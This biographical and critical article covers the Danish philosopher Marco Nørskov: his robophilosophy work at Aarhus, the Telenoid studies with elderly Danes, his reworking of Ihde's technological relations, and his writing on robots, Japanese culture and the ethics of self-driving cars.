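# Marco Nørskov: Aarhus philosopher of social robots

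## Who is Marco Nørskov, and how did his career develop?

Marco Nørskov is a philosopher in Denmark who works on social robots, machines designed to interact with people in ways people respond to as social. He took his PhD at Aarhus University, became assistant and then associate professor of philosophy there, and helped found the Robophilosophy conferences. Much of his research concerns androids, robots made to look and move like humans, and he did part of it with the Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) in Japan. He now works on data governance in the university's research administration and remains affiliated with its robophilosophy unit.

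### Social robots and robophilosophy

In the Goethe-Institut's *Social Robotics Learning How to Live With Robots*, Johanna Seibt, professor of philosophy at Aarhus, contrasts industrial robots with social robots, whose looks, movements, speech and responses lead people to take them for partners in a social exchange. Designers have intended these robots for elderly care, language tutoring and autism therapy, and for humbler jobs such as guiding tourists.

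Early philosophical discussion of social robots was mostly about ethics, such as whether a machine should stand in for a human carer or teacher. In *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), Seibt and Raul Hakli, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, describe a problem they consider more basic. Western philosophers have generally assumed that social relations are reciprocal, so both parties must be conscious, have intentions, reason, and answer to norms. People need not believe that a robot meets these conditions, yet studies of human–robot interaction find that they are quite willing to accept robots as social partners. So either these people are not interacting socially with the robots, or social interaction does not require reciprocity.

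Somebody who greets a robot as a joke shows nothing about what sociality requires. Seibt accepts this in the glossary entry *Robophilosophy*, and counts people's reactions as evidence against the traditional view only if they are sincere. She also argues that people who act socially towards robots cannot be merely pretending, because performing a social action towards something already brings that action about. A person who greets a robot has therefore greeted it. On her account, it is the robot that simulates a social action. The argument works best for acts like greeting, and it is less clear that anyone becomes a robot's friend just by acting like one.

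Seibt coined the word "robophilosophy" in 2013, echoing an earlier call for "robo-ethics", to signal that the trouble affected every branch of philosophy. Aarhus University's *What is "robophilosophy"?* gives the definition she and her colleagues settled on in 2014: "philosophy of, for, and by social robotics."

Philosophy *of* social robotics examines how the technology affects concepts people already have, as in the dispute over reciprocity. Philosophy *for* social robotics gives roboticists analysis they can use. Engineers describe their robots with words for human actions, such as "recognise", "greet" and "collaborate", and a philosopher can work out which functions a machine would need before "provides care" accurately described its work in a hospital. Philosophy *by* social robotics uses robots as research instruments. A philosopher could, for instance, program rival ethical theories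 into robots and find out which leads to decisions that fit people's moral intuitions, and in what settings.

### Early work and the dissertation

Nørskov was working on the subject before it had a name. In the preface to their 2017 volume, Hakli and Seibt thank him for promoting the philosophy of social robotics in the Aarhus department since 2008, and write that it is "ultimately due to him" that they and other Aarhus philosophers began to explore the field. Prefaces tend to be generous, but Seibt had named the field and led the research on it at Aarhus, so she had little reason to credit someone else with its beginnings.

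Nørskov cites his Aarhus dissertation as *Prolegomena to Social Robotics: Philosophical Inquiries into Perspectives on Human-Robot Interaction* and dates it 2011, while Seibt gives the title as *Prolegomena to a Philosophy of Social Robotics*. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, dates his PhD to 2012, so he probably submitted the thesis in 2011 and received the degree the next year. The directory also lists Japanese philosophy as one of his specialisms. This fits Seibt's grouping of the thesis with works that move from reflecting on robots within one culture to comparing cultures.

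One section of the thesis grew into a journal article, Nørskov (2014), *Revisiting Ihde's Fourfold "Technological Relationships"*. It starts from the work of Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology who distinguished four ways in which people relate to the world through their devices. In an embodiment relation, the device becomes part of the user's perception, as a hearing aid does once the wearer stops noticing it. In a hermeneutic relation, the user reads the device to learn about something else, as a technician reads the instruments of a nuclear power plant. In an alterity relation, the device itself is the other party, like the opponent in a computer game. In a background relation, the device runs without anyone thinking about it, as a heating system does.

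Nørskov cut Ihde's four categories to two, although Ihde's critics had often asked for more. His test case was the Telenoid, a remotely operated android with a deliberately neutral, minimal human appearance. A webcam tracks the operator's neck movements, and the robot copies them. With a little practice this becomes second nature, so it counts as embodiment. To make the robot hug somebody, the operator presses a button on a touch screen. The operator feels nothing in return and has to interpret what is happening as a hug, which makes the relation hermeneutic. This raises the question of how to classify the relation when the operator nods and hugs at the same moment.

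Nørskov writes deg(E) for the total degree of embodiment at a given moment and deg(H) for the total degree of hermeneutics. One could call the relation as a whole embodied if deg(E) > deg(H) and hermeneutic if deg(E) < deg(H). Nørskov denies that the case where deg(E) = deg(H) needs a new kind of relation. Ihde had allowed that his four relations form a continuum, and Nørskov concludes from this that neither degree ever falls to zero. He argues that alterity and background relations are therefore ratios between embodiment and hermeneutics, and illustrates this with a video-game opponent and an air conditioner.

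A machine therefore doesn't belong permanently to one category. A care worker who operates the Telenoid during a lively conversation may forget the equipment. With a resident who is indifferent to the robot or dislikes it, the same worker notices the screen again and has to interpret it. The ratio has changed even though the technology is the same. Nørskov refers his readers to Dōgen, the thirteenth-century Japanese Zen thinker, for the idea that relations vary in this way over time. The reference is unusual in a paper of this kind and suggests where his interests lay.

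The reduction depends on what he calls a distributive law, by which a person's relation to a technology as a whole can be deduced from their relations to its separate functions. He assumes this rather than argues for it, and it looks like the weakest part of the paper, because a conversation held through a robot could well have a character that nodding and hugging do not have on their own. He does acknowledge that the functions deg(E) and deg(H) are ad hoc, and he leaves open whether anyone can determine them more exactly and whether the two remaining categories might reduce to one.

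### PENSOR, the Research Unit and INSOR

Nørskov thanks Seibt for her comments on drafts of the article, and notes that he made most of the changes to the thesis version within PENSOR, the Aarhus research group for Philosophical Enquiries in Social Robotics, which ran from 2012 to 2015. The Velux Foundation funded the group's project on social robotics and human self-understanding. According to Seibt, the group had ten core members and six affiliated researchers, and was the first in Europe to study the philosophical side of social robotics across so wide a range of disciplines. Philosophers worked with psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists, among others. This mix of disciplines influenced what Nørskov published. In 2020, for example, he, Seibt, Hakli and three others from the group published a 37-item questionnaire for measuring attitudes towards social robots.

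Seibt had come to robots from metaphysics. According to the biography in Hakli and Seibt's volume, she trained at Pittsburgh and Konstanz and taught at the University of Texas at Austin before Aarhus. She works mainly on ontology, the study of what kinds of things there are, and in particular on process ontology, which treats processes rather than objects as basic. Her account of robots as simulating social actions draws directly on this work, since she defines simulation as a similarity between processes.

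Hakli, who had a background in the philosophy of social action, was a member of PENSOR at Aarhus in 2014. His talk that year, *Social Robotics and Social Interaction*, addressed a puzzle raised by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's view that even a conversation requires a joint commitment from the parties. People who talk to robots often seem to regard the exchange as social without attributing to the robot all the capacities that philosophers require. Hakli asked what this means for the concept of social interaction, both in ordinary use and in philosophical theory. He has since returned to Helsinki, where he is a university researcher in practical philosophy, and he still regularly co-edits with Nørskov.

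Seibt founded and directs the Research Unit for Robophilosophy, which succeeded PENSOR and later added "Integrative Social Robotics" to its name. According to *Johanna Seibt*, a profile from TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology, the unit has 11 local and 18 associated researchers from nine countries. Aarhus University says the unit's task is to answer questions in social robotics that need philosophical expertise, including newer kinds such as the intercultural philosophy of technology, which was Nørskov's area.

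The unit's largest project was INSOR, which began on 1 July 2016 with money from the Carlsberg Foundation. The project page, *INSOR What Social Robots Can and Should Do*, lists Seibt as coordinator of a team of 25 researchers from 11 disciplines and names Nørskov as one of eleven contributors. The team aimed to develop and test a method called Integrative Social Robotics, in which researchers who study human interaction, including those who study values, help develop a robot application instead of judging the finished product. The applications were meant to promote values such as fairness, autonomy and creative self-realisation. One strand tested remotely operated robots in dispute mediation, though Nørskov did not co-write the two resulting papers, published in 2019 and 2020. The project was due to finish in June 2021, but Aarhus University records its end date as 28 February 2025. The university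 also records a grant of about 15.2 million Danish kroner.

In August 2014, Nørskov was an assistant professor and one of the main organisers of the first Robophilosophy conference. Rasmussen (2014) interviewed him in that role for the university's news service, in *Robots challenge human self-understanding*. He had become an associate professor by the time the university published *ANOTHER researchers*, the staff list for the android project of which he was principal investigator. The list gives his research areas as the philosophy of technology and of robotics, intercultural philosophy, and Japanese philosophy and religion.

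He spent a good deal of his time explaining the subject to others. Aarhus University's *Activities*, a log of his engagements from 2016 to 2021, lists a talk in Danish on philosophical perspectives on androids in November 2016 and another in March 2018 on the potential and challenges of robots and automation. In June 2018 he sat on two panels, one on bringing the technical sciences and the arts together and the other on whether Denmark would get a new Niels Bohr. He also reviewed for journals and advised on project proposals.

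### The move to data governance

Nørskov is now a special consultant in data governance at Aarhus University, according to his staff page, *Marco Nørskov*, and no longer holds a teaching post in philosophy. The page lists his primary affiliation as the Research Data Office, part of the university's research support services. The university set up the office because the rules on research data had multiplied. According to *Welcome to the Research Data Office*, it brought together the data protection unit, advice on data management, the work on open science, and support with export controls and the national guidelines on international research cooperation, so researchers can now take all of these questions to one place.

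He is still partly involved in robophilosophy. Aarhus University's *Our Team* page, which the Research Unit revised on 17 August 2026, lists him in a core team of six under his data governance title. The list also includes Seibt, as professor, but not Hakli.

Other profiles give different job titles. PhilPeople still lists him as associate professor, as does the publisher's text for *Robophilosophy*, a handbook by Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov that MIT Press published in January 2026. The publisher's text for *Culturally Sustainable Social Robotics*, a collection edited by Hakli, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), describes him as a senior researcher at the Research Unit. The staff page is the most reliable source because it is his employer's own record of the post, including his building and room number, and the Research Unit's list agrees with it. Biographies in academic books are often out of date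 when the books are published. Seibt cited the MIT Press handbook as forthcoming in 2017, so its description of him may be an old one.

The publisher may have used "senior researcher" loosely, or it may be the title of a post he held between the associate professorship and his present one. Neither university page lists a starting date for the consultancy. The revision date at the foot of the staff page, 1 July 2025, refers to the web template, not to his appointment. He had made the move by August 2026 at the latest.

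## What did he study with Japanese android researchers?

Nørskov worked with Japanese android researchers mainly on one robot, the Telenoid, and how elderly people in Denmark responded to it. He later led his own android project and wrote about the place of robots in Japanese culture.

### His tie to ATR

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a professor of robotics at Osaka University, builds androids partly to find out what human beings are like. In 2014 he gave a keynote on "android philosophy" at the first Robophilosophy conference, which Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov organised. He argued that cognitive scientists had concentrated on basic brain functions and paid less attention to heart, mind and consciousness. He said researchers could study these by observing how people and androids interact, and philosophers could use the androids as testbeds.

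Nørskov's conference report *Robo-Philosophy, 20–23 August* (2014) lists two affiliations for him: philosophy at Aarhus and the Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories at ATR. The publisher's note on *Social Robots* (2015), a collection he edited, calls him a "cooperative researcher" at the laboratories. His biography in Aarhus University's *Workshop Description*, for a 2018 workshop on robots in Japan, gives him much the same title. He therefore kept this affiliation for about four years at least, alongside his post at Aarhus. The title suggests he was an outside collaborator rather than a member of staff.

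These biographies give no dates for research stays in Japan, and Aarhus University's log of his activities from 2016 to 2021 lists no stays there. His published fieldwork took place in Denmark, with a robot from Ishiguro's laboratories. When the university gave Ishiguro an honorary doctorate, its *Honorary doctorate 2021* described about a decade of collaboration and dated the Research Unit's use of Ishiguro's robots to 2012.

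### The Telenoid in Danish homes

Nørskov's main co-author from the laboratories was Ryuji Yamazaki, who also belonged to PENSOR in Aarhus and later moved to Osaka University. Aarhus University lists Yamazaki's interests as telecare for elderly people, robot ethics, and what happens to a person's identity when they are present through a robot's body.

The Telenoid plays its operator's voice and copies their head movements. The operator sits at a laptop in another room, wearing a headset with sensors, and the system sends sound and movement over a wireless network. The robot's lips follow the speech, and its eyes move automatically. A camera and a microphone let the operator see and hear the other person through the laptop. Unlike two people on the telephone, they have different experiences, because the operator looks at a screen while the other person talks to a figure across the table. The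 designers kept that figure neutral so that an apparent age or sex would not interfere with what the listener imagined from the voice and movements.

Yamazaki and Nørskov first helped take the Telenoid robot into the homes of elderly Danes, hoping it could ease social isolation. Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2014), in *Acceptability of a Teleoperated Android by Senior Citizens in Danish Society*, reported that people with and without dementia responded positively and found various ways to converse with it. People who had never used the Telenoid had reacted negatively in media reports. The same six authors, including Ishiguro and Nørskov, had written in 2012 that elderly people in Denmark and Japan shared a strong attachment to the robot's huggable, minimal design.

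People who agree to let an android into their home may well like robots already, so researchers have to ask about attitudes beforehand to find out whether meeting a robot changes them. Damholdt, Nørskov and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots* that most studies of such encounters had not done this, citing the 2012 study among others. They designed their own pilot study to include this step.

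### Lunch with a robot

The study took place at a rehabilitation centre in Jutland, where people stay for up to six weeks after leaving hospital. Staff invited residents they considered poor eaters, who might benefit from company at meals. The researchers excluded anyone with signs of dementia, a neurological disease, or severe sight or hearing problems. Fourteen people, ten of them men, completed the study. The average age of the fourteen was about 75.

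Each resident first answered questions about personality and anthropomorphic thinking, which means treating things as if they were human. A new questionnaire then measured their attitudes to robots on five main subscales. Socio-practical relatedness included taking the Telenoid's advice about medication. Intimate-personal relatedness covered having one at home, and whether the owner would keep it in a broom cupboard. Moral relatedness included whether the Telenoid had a right to electricity. Mental relatedness concerned whether it could be happy or have hobbies. Psychological relatedness concerned whether the resident would feel sorry for it if others were cruel to it.

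The researchers told seven residents that a person would be operating the robot, and told the other seven nothing about how it worked. A third group, the control, was to eat with a member of staff. Over the next three days, each resident had up to three lunches in their own room with the Telenoid across the table. One of three occupational therapists talked through it from the next room, mostly about the food, the weather and the resident's health. The therapists had instructions to answer truthfully if anyone asked how the robot worked, but nobody asked. A week after the first questionnaire, the residents answered it again.

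Damholdt and colleagues found no statistically significant change on any subscale. The average total score rose from 43.46 to 46.23, but if attitudes had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 36% of the time (p = 0.361). Intimate-personal relatedness came closest to a significant change, rising from 8.21 to 9.71 (p = 0.078). The informed and uninformed residents did not differ significantly either. On socio-practical relatedness, the informed group rose by 1.57 points and the uninformed group fell by 2.86, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.066). This could mean that people trust a robot's advice more when they know a person is giving it.

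Fourteen people are too few to show that attitudes stay the same. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if the change is large, around 0.8 standard deviations. A difference between two groups of seven would have to be roughly twice as large to have the same chance of being detected. The study therefore rules out a dramatic change in attitudes, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

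The researchers also had trouble recruiting participants and had to abandon the control group after signing up three people. Without it, they could not have separated the effect of the robot from that of having company at lunch, even if attitudes had changed. They never asked the uninformed residents how they thought the robot worked, though hearing a human voice chat about the soup was a fairly strong clue that a person was speaking through it. Nobody touched the Telenoid, although hugging is one of its main functions. The researchers left hugging out because they thought it would be unethical to require staff to hug residents in the control group.

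### The personality correlations

The study's positive findings concern personality. More extraverted residents tended to change more favourably on intimate-personal relatedness (r = 0.619) and psychological relatedness (r = 0.581). Those higher in neuroticism, a tendency towards distress and negative feelings, tended to change less favourably on mental relatedness (r = −0.582). So did those more inclined to anthropomorphic thinking, and that correlation was the strongest of the four (r = −0.662). The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association, so all four are fairly strong.

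Damholdt and colleagues found these four correlations by testing thirty, pairing each of five attitude changes with five personality traits and anthropomorphic thinking. Three of the four came from the twenty-five tests that involved personality. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce an average of 1.25 significant results in those twenty-five tests and 1.5 in all thirty. If the tests were independent, chance would produce three or more in twenty-five about 13% of the time, and four or more in thirty about 6% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, since the tests all used the same fourteen people and related questions.

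The standard safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Damholdt and colleagues chose not to apply it because the study was small and exploratory. They also reported effect sizes. With fourteen people and twenty-five tests, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to pass the corrected threshold, and none of the four correlations does.

Extraversion looks the most promising, because its correlations with all five subscales were positive and a third one came close to significance. Neuroticism is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest it goes with an inflexible mind-set that blocks change, but its correlations with the other four subscales were positive.

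The published figures for mental relatedness, the subscale behind two of the four significant results, are also inconsistent. The average for all fourteen residents rises by 1.35 points, but the average for the informed group falls by 0.43 and the average for the uninformed group rises by 0.29. With seven residents in each group, the overall change should be about −0.07. At least one of the figures is probably a misprint, but the inconsistency is another reason not to rely much on these correlations.

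### What the videos added

The researchers also filmed the lunches, and the videos show a change that the questionnaires did not capture. At the first lunch, residents hesitated before speaking to the robot. By the second, many greeted it as they would an acquaintance, some before they were fully in the room. One man who had hardly looked at it on the first day was calling it Sussi by the last. A woman waited about seven minutes for the sound to work, then asked the robot's name and settled on Robert. The residents stayed polite even when the robot's head shook or its voice cut out.

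They did not need to mistake the robot for a person to behave this way. A man in the uninformed group said he was no longer shy in front of it "because I know you are just sitting here as a robot". Earlier, he had hoped that it had had enough electricity, so that it was not starving. His behaviour fits the puzzle that Seibt and Hakli had raised about reciprocity, since he kept up a warm social exchange with something he described as a robot. But he was talking to an occupational therapist throughout, whether he knew it or not, which makes the Telenoid an awkward test of whether people can be social with a robot.

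Damholdt and colleagues explained the unchanged questionnaire scores with the action-based model of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people revise an attitude when it pulls them towards one action and the situation pulls them towards another. The residents felt no such conflict. Within minutes they settled into polite lunchtime conversation and kept to it, so a resident who disliked robots had no need to stop disliking them. If this is right, everyday contact with social robots will do little to soften negative views, and researchers who want to study attitude change must create unusual situations in which people feel torn. The idea deserves a test, but the fourteen questionnaires could not establish that the residents' attitudes had stayed the same.

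### Measuring attitudes to robots

A group of psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers had written the questionnaire. The 2015 version, called ASOR-5, had 35 items and had not yet been validated. A year after the lunch study appeared, Damholdt, Olesen and colleagues, again including Nørskov, still described the validation as planned.

The group collected answers to the 37-item version of 2020 from 339 people and used factor analysis, which finds sets of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. If the five kinds of relatedness were separate attitudes, the analysis should have found five sets, but it found three, made up of 25 items: ascription of mental capacities, of socio-practical capacities and of socio-moral status. Intimate-personal and psychological relatedness, the subscales behind the two extraversion results, did not form their own factors. This further weakens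 the evidence from the 2015 correlations, because those subscales may not have measured distinct attitudes.

Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024), who were outside the group, later tested the 25 items on 202 people, each of whom watched a video of one of four robots, including the Telenoid. Their paper, *Attitudes towards Social Robots (ASOR)*, did not replicate the three factors. The data suggested four or six, and only the items on mental capacities grouped roughly as expected. The socio-moral items had low reliability, with a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for the mental ones.

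Some respondents could not tell what certain items meant. When asked whether a robot could feel pain, they did not know if the question meant real or simulated pain. Others would not say whether they would take financial advice from a delivery robot, because it was not built to give any. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues still call the scale promising. Their results come from brief videos rather than meetings with robots, so they do not establish how the scale would perform in a care home. But the confusion over pain is a difficulty for a scale from a research group whose philosophers had carefully distinguished performing an action from simulating one.

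### Androids as Significant Others

The humanities section of the Danish Council for Independent Research funded Nørskov's android project, ANOTHER ("Androids as Significant Others"). Aarhus University's *Projects* lists it as running from 2016 to 2022, with five researchers from three disciplines and two countries. They included Yamazaki and Sladjana Nørskov, who studies technology in organisations. She has published on robot-mediated job interviews as "S. Nørskov", and readers can easily mistake her papers for his.

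The project description for Aarhus University's *Androids as Significant Others* presents the hypothesis that a highly realistic android will make for livelier interaction if it imitates human limitations, whereas engineers generally try to make robots more capable. Its examples of these limitations are uniqueness and finitude. No copy can replace a particular person, and people die, but a robot's owner can repair it or load its software into another body. The idea seems to be that people matter to each other partly because they can lose each other, so an android nobody could lose would never quite become a significant other.

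The hypothesis is open to doubt because an imitated limit may not affect people as a real one does. Someone who knows that the manufacturer can restore the android has less reason to treat its time as precious. If the effect appears only in people who don't know this, the design relies on deceiving them. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that the limit was artificial and letting others assume it was real, much as the lunch study varied what residents knew about the operator.

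Nørskov planned to start with a phenomenological analysis, a close description of how these limits shape people's experience of one another. He would then derive specific parameters for an android to imitate, test the theory in a pilot study and apply for a design patent. Aarhus University's *Publications* lists four works from the project: the 2016 paper on the attitude scale, a chapter on the ethics of self-driving cars that he wrote with the Aarhus philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, and two works about robots and Japan. None of them reports a pilot study of androids with human limits. His activity log includes several lectures on androids and philosophy, but no experiment or patent application.

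These lists may be incomplete, since the publications page omits the 2020 article on the attitude scale. Still, he seems to have pursued the philosophical side of ANOTHER without publishing any experimental results from it. The lunch study cannot replace the missing experiment, because it came before the project and used the Telenoid. That robot is close to the opposite of what the hypothesis requires, since its designers removed the details that would make it a particular individual. Residents gave it some individuality by naming it Sussi or Robert.

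### Robots and Japan

In a 2018 paper, Nørskov and Yamazaki interpret this bareness through a Japanese concept of nature. In this concept, the artificial and the natural are not opposites, and people value a conventional, idealised form above the original state. A gardener may carefully prune a pine for decades, for example, and admirers may find it truer to nature than a wild tree.

The paper compares this idea with the design of the Telenoid in three respects: deliberate minimalisation, enhanced access to an ideal state, and taming the wild. The first is easy to see in such a bare robot. The second plausibly corresponds to the neutral face, which leaves the listener free to imagine the person speaking. The third is harder to link to any one feature.

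The argument is conceptual and supports only the conclusion that one can interpret the Telenoid this way. It does not show that Ishiguro's team had the concept in mind or that Japanese users like the robot because of it. Nørskov and Yamazaki's own fieldwork is evidence against the claim about users, because elderly Danes had taken to the same minimal design without growing up with a Japanese idea of nature.

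He wrote the other paper with Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist of Japan at the University of Michigan, to introduce a workshop at the 2018 Robophilosophy conference. They observe that writers often treat robots made in Japan as inseparable from Japanese culture, but discuss European and American robots as if local culture had no influence on them. They propose studying Japanese robots at three levels: local, global and "glocal", where the local and the global mix. They also wanted to develop a method for describing both what robots have in common across these levels and how they differ.

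The workshop talks described in Aarhus University's programme covered influences more specific than national character. One speaker examined how Japanese roboticists were coping with a government programme to promote military research, which had revived a dispute in the universities about pacifism. Robertson compared the makers of robotic exoskeletons in Japan and the United States, and asked which kinds of bodies they favoured. Nørskov and the Aarhus sociologist Anemone Platz returned to androids and the Japanese notion of nature. Their talk was open to the objection that he and Robertson had raised, because they interpreted Japanese robots through Japanese culture. A companion study that interpreted a Danish or American robot through local ideas of nature would have answered that objection.

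## What does he argue that robots do to human life?

Nørskov argues that robots change how people relate to one another, for better or worse. In 2012 he and Seibt asked whether a robot could restore something people lose when they communicate online. Ten years later he was writing mainly about the harm that widespread use of robots could cause.

### Giving the internet a body

Seibt and Nørskov (2012), in *"Embodying" the internet*, start from two claims other writers had made about online communication. The first is that it alters how people construct their personal identity, meaning the value-laden stories about themselves that they identify with. The second is that it creates special conditions for moral agency, which might gradually change people's moral intuitions. Those writers blamed both effects on the "disembodied" character of internet communication.

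Seibt and Nørskov ask whether communication robots such as the Telenoid could partly reverse the change by supplying the missing body. They draw on the philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished addressing another person as a "Thou" from dealing with something as an "It", and who thought that people become selves by meeting a Thou. They translate his claims into the terms of cognitive orientation theory, a psychological theory of motivation, so that scientists can work with them. They end with an empirical hypothesis for cognitive scientists, which bears on whether talking through a robot could become a new kind of ethically sensitive encounter that helps to form the self.

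This conclusion is modest, but it depends on the internet having changed people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists similar fears that came to nothing, such as the fear that telephones would destroy personal communication. It also lists some that came true, including that cars would kill children and transform the landscape. Because this record is mixed, the claims about the internet need their own evidence.

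The Telenoid also gives only one of the two people a body to face. The operator, at a laptop, has an encounter about as disembodied as a video call. This matters if a Buberian encounter has to be mutual. The lunch study in Jutland can't settle this either, because its questionnaire measured attitudes to robots and didn't cover identity or moral sensitivity.

### One robot from both ends

In his paper on Don Ihde, Nørskov closely examined the operator's side. He used embodiment and hermeneutics to build alterity relations, where the device is the other party, and background relations, where it runs unnoticed. This required two assumptions.

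The first assumption is that a relation counts as alterity or background whenever the ratio deg(E)/deg(H) is equal or close to 1. The second is that the relation is alterity if both degrees are high and background if both are low.

He tests this on Ihde's own examples. People playing a video game sway with the action even though the controller does not register their swaying, which suggests a high degree of embodiment. The degree of hermeneutics is harder to establish, because Ihde had written that the world of a game refers to nothing beyond itself. Nørskov disagrees, arguing that players understand an opponent's moves because they already know about castles, swords and ambushes, and would be lost if they saw only lines of code. Both degrees are therefore high, so the opponent counts as an "other", as Ihde said it should.

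Nørskov has more difficulty with the air conditioner. Hardly anyone pays attention to it, so the degree of hermeneutics is low. But Ihde identifies embodiment by the user no longer noticing the device, so an air conditioner should score highly on it. Nørskov replies that the cool air belongs to the world and not to the machine, which stays on the wall, does not move with the user, and often runs at a temperature chosen by an office or supermarket. These observations are reasonable, but he uses them to replace Ihde's test with a different one, closeness to the user's body and needs, at the point where the original would give the wrong answer.

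The ratio is also misleading when both degrees are small. Suppose an air conditioner scores 0.08 for embodiment and 0.01 for hermeneutics on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores are very low, as a background relation requires, but their ratio is 8, so the first assumption rules that relation out. Using the difference between the scores would avoid this. Nørskov calls his notation "pseudo mathematical" and does not commit to a quantitative reading, so this is a fault in the formulation that he could repair.

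The Telenoid case raises a deeper problem. When the operator nods and presses the hug button at the same moment, the degrees of embodiment and hermeneutics may both be high. Nørskov accepts that this makes the relation one of alterity, and suggests that it might even rank above the relation with a video-game opponent. Yet the operator is the person least likely to treat the Telenoid as somebody, because for the operator the other party is the resident at the far end. The residents were the ones who gave the robot names. A surgeon who works through a remote-controlled instrument while reading a monitor would raise the same difficulty. High degrees of embodiment and hermeneutics seem to show that a person is absorbed in a task, which is different from facing a quasi-person.

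Nørskov says less about the listener. He notes that the Telenoid appears as an interaction partner as well as a link between two people. During a 2011 pilot in the Danish municipality of Svendborg, in which he took part, one man stood up and gave the robot a big, silent hug. In Ihde's terms, the man could have been embracing the robot itself (an alterity relation) or reading its gestures as signs from the operator (a hermeneutic relation). The listener's relation can also change, as the operator's does. It would be different with a silent operator than with a talkative one, and hugging a loved one differs from hugging a stranger even if the robot moves its arms in the same way.

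The main rival approach, from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, adds categories to Ihde's list. FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation* explains that he wanted to cover brain implants, home automation and augmented reality, where technology begins to merge with the body or its surroundings. In what he called a "cyborg relation", nobody can separate the human and technological shares of an experience. He also described a "composite relation", as when a radio telescope gives people access to something that only a technology can detect.

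Nørskov answers that neither case needs a new category. Someone who doesn't notice their implant is in an embodiment relation with it, and moves towards a hermeneutic one as they become aware of how it shapes what they perceive. An astronomer working out what a telescope shows is interpreting a device, as a technician does when reading a dial. This reply works if the only question is how things seem to the user, but Verbeek was also asking who or what is having the experience. Nørskov concedes that Verbeek's extra assumptions yield more information, so the two theories compete less than they first appear to.

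Nørskov ends the paper by asking whether fixed categories can adequately describe people, technologies and the world. His 2016 chapter, *Technological Dangers and the Potential of Human-Robot Interaction*, addresses a closely related question. In the subtitle, he describes it as an investigation of "fundamental epistemological mechanisms of discrimination", meaning how we tell one thing from another. The way people classify robots has practical consequences. An owner who classes the Telenoid as an appliance can comfortably put it in the broom cupboard, while one who classes it as a companion may feel uneasy doing so. Nørskov's work with Yamazaki on the natural and the artificial suggests that not every distinction is fixed. Some are still worth defending, such as the one between real and simulated pain, because a carer who stopped making it would be a worse carer.

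### Who answers for a self-driving car?

Robots can also make decisions that people used to make. In *The automation of ethics*, a chapter in Routledge's *Designing Robots, Designing Humans*, Rodogno and Nørskov (2019) use self-driving cars as their example. They describe three features of moral life: people have limited understanding and motivation, moral norms govern only part of what people do to one another, and some choices are inescapably tragic. They argue that many central moral practices respond to these features or express them. People would have little use for forgiveness, for example, if nobody ever misjudged a situation or acted from weakness.

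Rodogno and Nørskov think self-driving cars would disrupt moral practices in two ways. First, programmers have to write a car's instructions before it meets a dilemma on the road, so they must proceed as if the dilemma had an uncontroversial answer. Second, crashes would still hurt people, but it would be harder to find anyone to take responsibility, by which they mean doing what people normally do to repair relations after a harm. They call this a "partial truncation" of moral practices.

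Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* questions how much attention writers give to dilemmas like the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. It argues that anyone who understands the mathematics behind how these vehicles learn will see that many other design choices matter far more morally.

This weakens the example more than the argument. Designers still have to decide, for instance, how much delay to accept to give cyclists more room, and their decision applies to every journey the cars make. But such trade-offs are seldom tragic, and governments already settle some of them in advance when they set speed limits. Rodogno and Nørskov's first disruption is therefore probably rarer than their emphasis on dilemmas suggests.

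The philosopher John Danaher shares their belief in tragic choices but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about responsibility. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he defines a tragic choice as a conflict in which a person must sacrifice one obligation or value to another, and that leaves a moral "taint" whatever they do. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to another person moves the distress onto them. Present-day machines feel no distress, so handing it to a machine causes less distress overall, provided nobody then insists on finding a human to blame. Danaher concludes that some gaps in responsibility are welcome.

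Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, holds that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for the outcome. On this view, hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a good arbitrator is a different act from making the arbitrator's decision, and that people carry too much blame for tragic choices anyway. Critics also worry that companies could use machines to evade blame. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it, and he suggests social insurance funds to compensate people harmed by the machine's decision.

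An insurance fund would meet only part of Rodogno and Nørskov's concern. It can pay a bereaved family, but it can't apologise to them or explain what happened. Danaher himself cites a European Commission report that separates a compensation gap, where nobody pays, from an accountability gap, where nobody gives a public account of the harm. His argument also covers only tragic choices. If a car hits someone because its maker skimped on testing, no dilemma excuses anyone, and the worry about missing accountability is just as strong.

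A better objection to the first disruption comes from Danaher's article, which discusses COMPAS, a system that several American states used to predict whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. The dispute over its treatment of black defendants showed that a system cannot satisfy every reasonable criterion of fairness at once. Defenders of such systems argue that they make hard trade-offs explicit. Programming a rule could therefore reveal a moral conflict that a human driver would settle in a split second and never examine. But the manufacturer would have to publish the rule, because a secret one would leave the public with the false certainty that Rodogno and Nørskov fear.

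### Robotification and ethical cleansing

Nørskov then moved from one machine to robots across society. In *Robotification & ethical cleansing*, Nørskov (2022) argues that "massive robotic integration" would severely challenge people's social and cultural lifeworlds, the everyday settings of shared habit and meaning. He examines the processes and structures underlying robotics through Martin Heidegger's and Keiji Nishitani's accounts of science and technology, and uses the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's theory of modernity to assess the risk. He admits that the result is "mainly melancholic". He also lectured under the same title in October 2021, according to Aarhus University.

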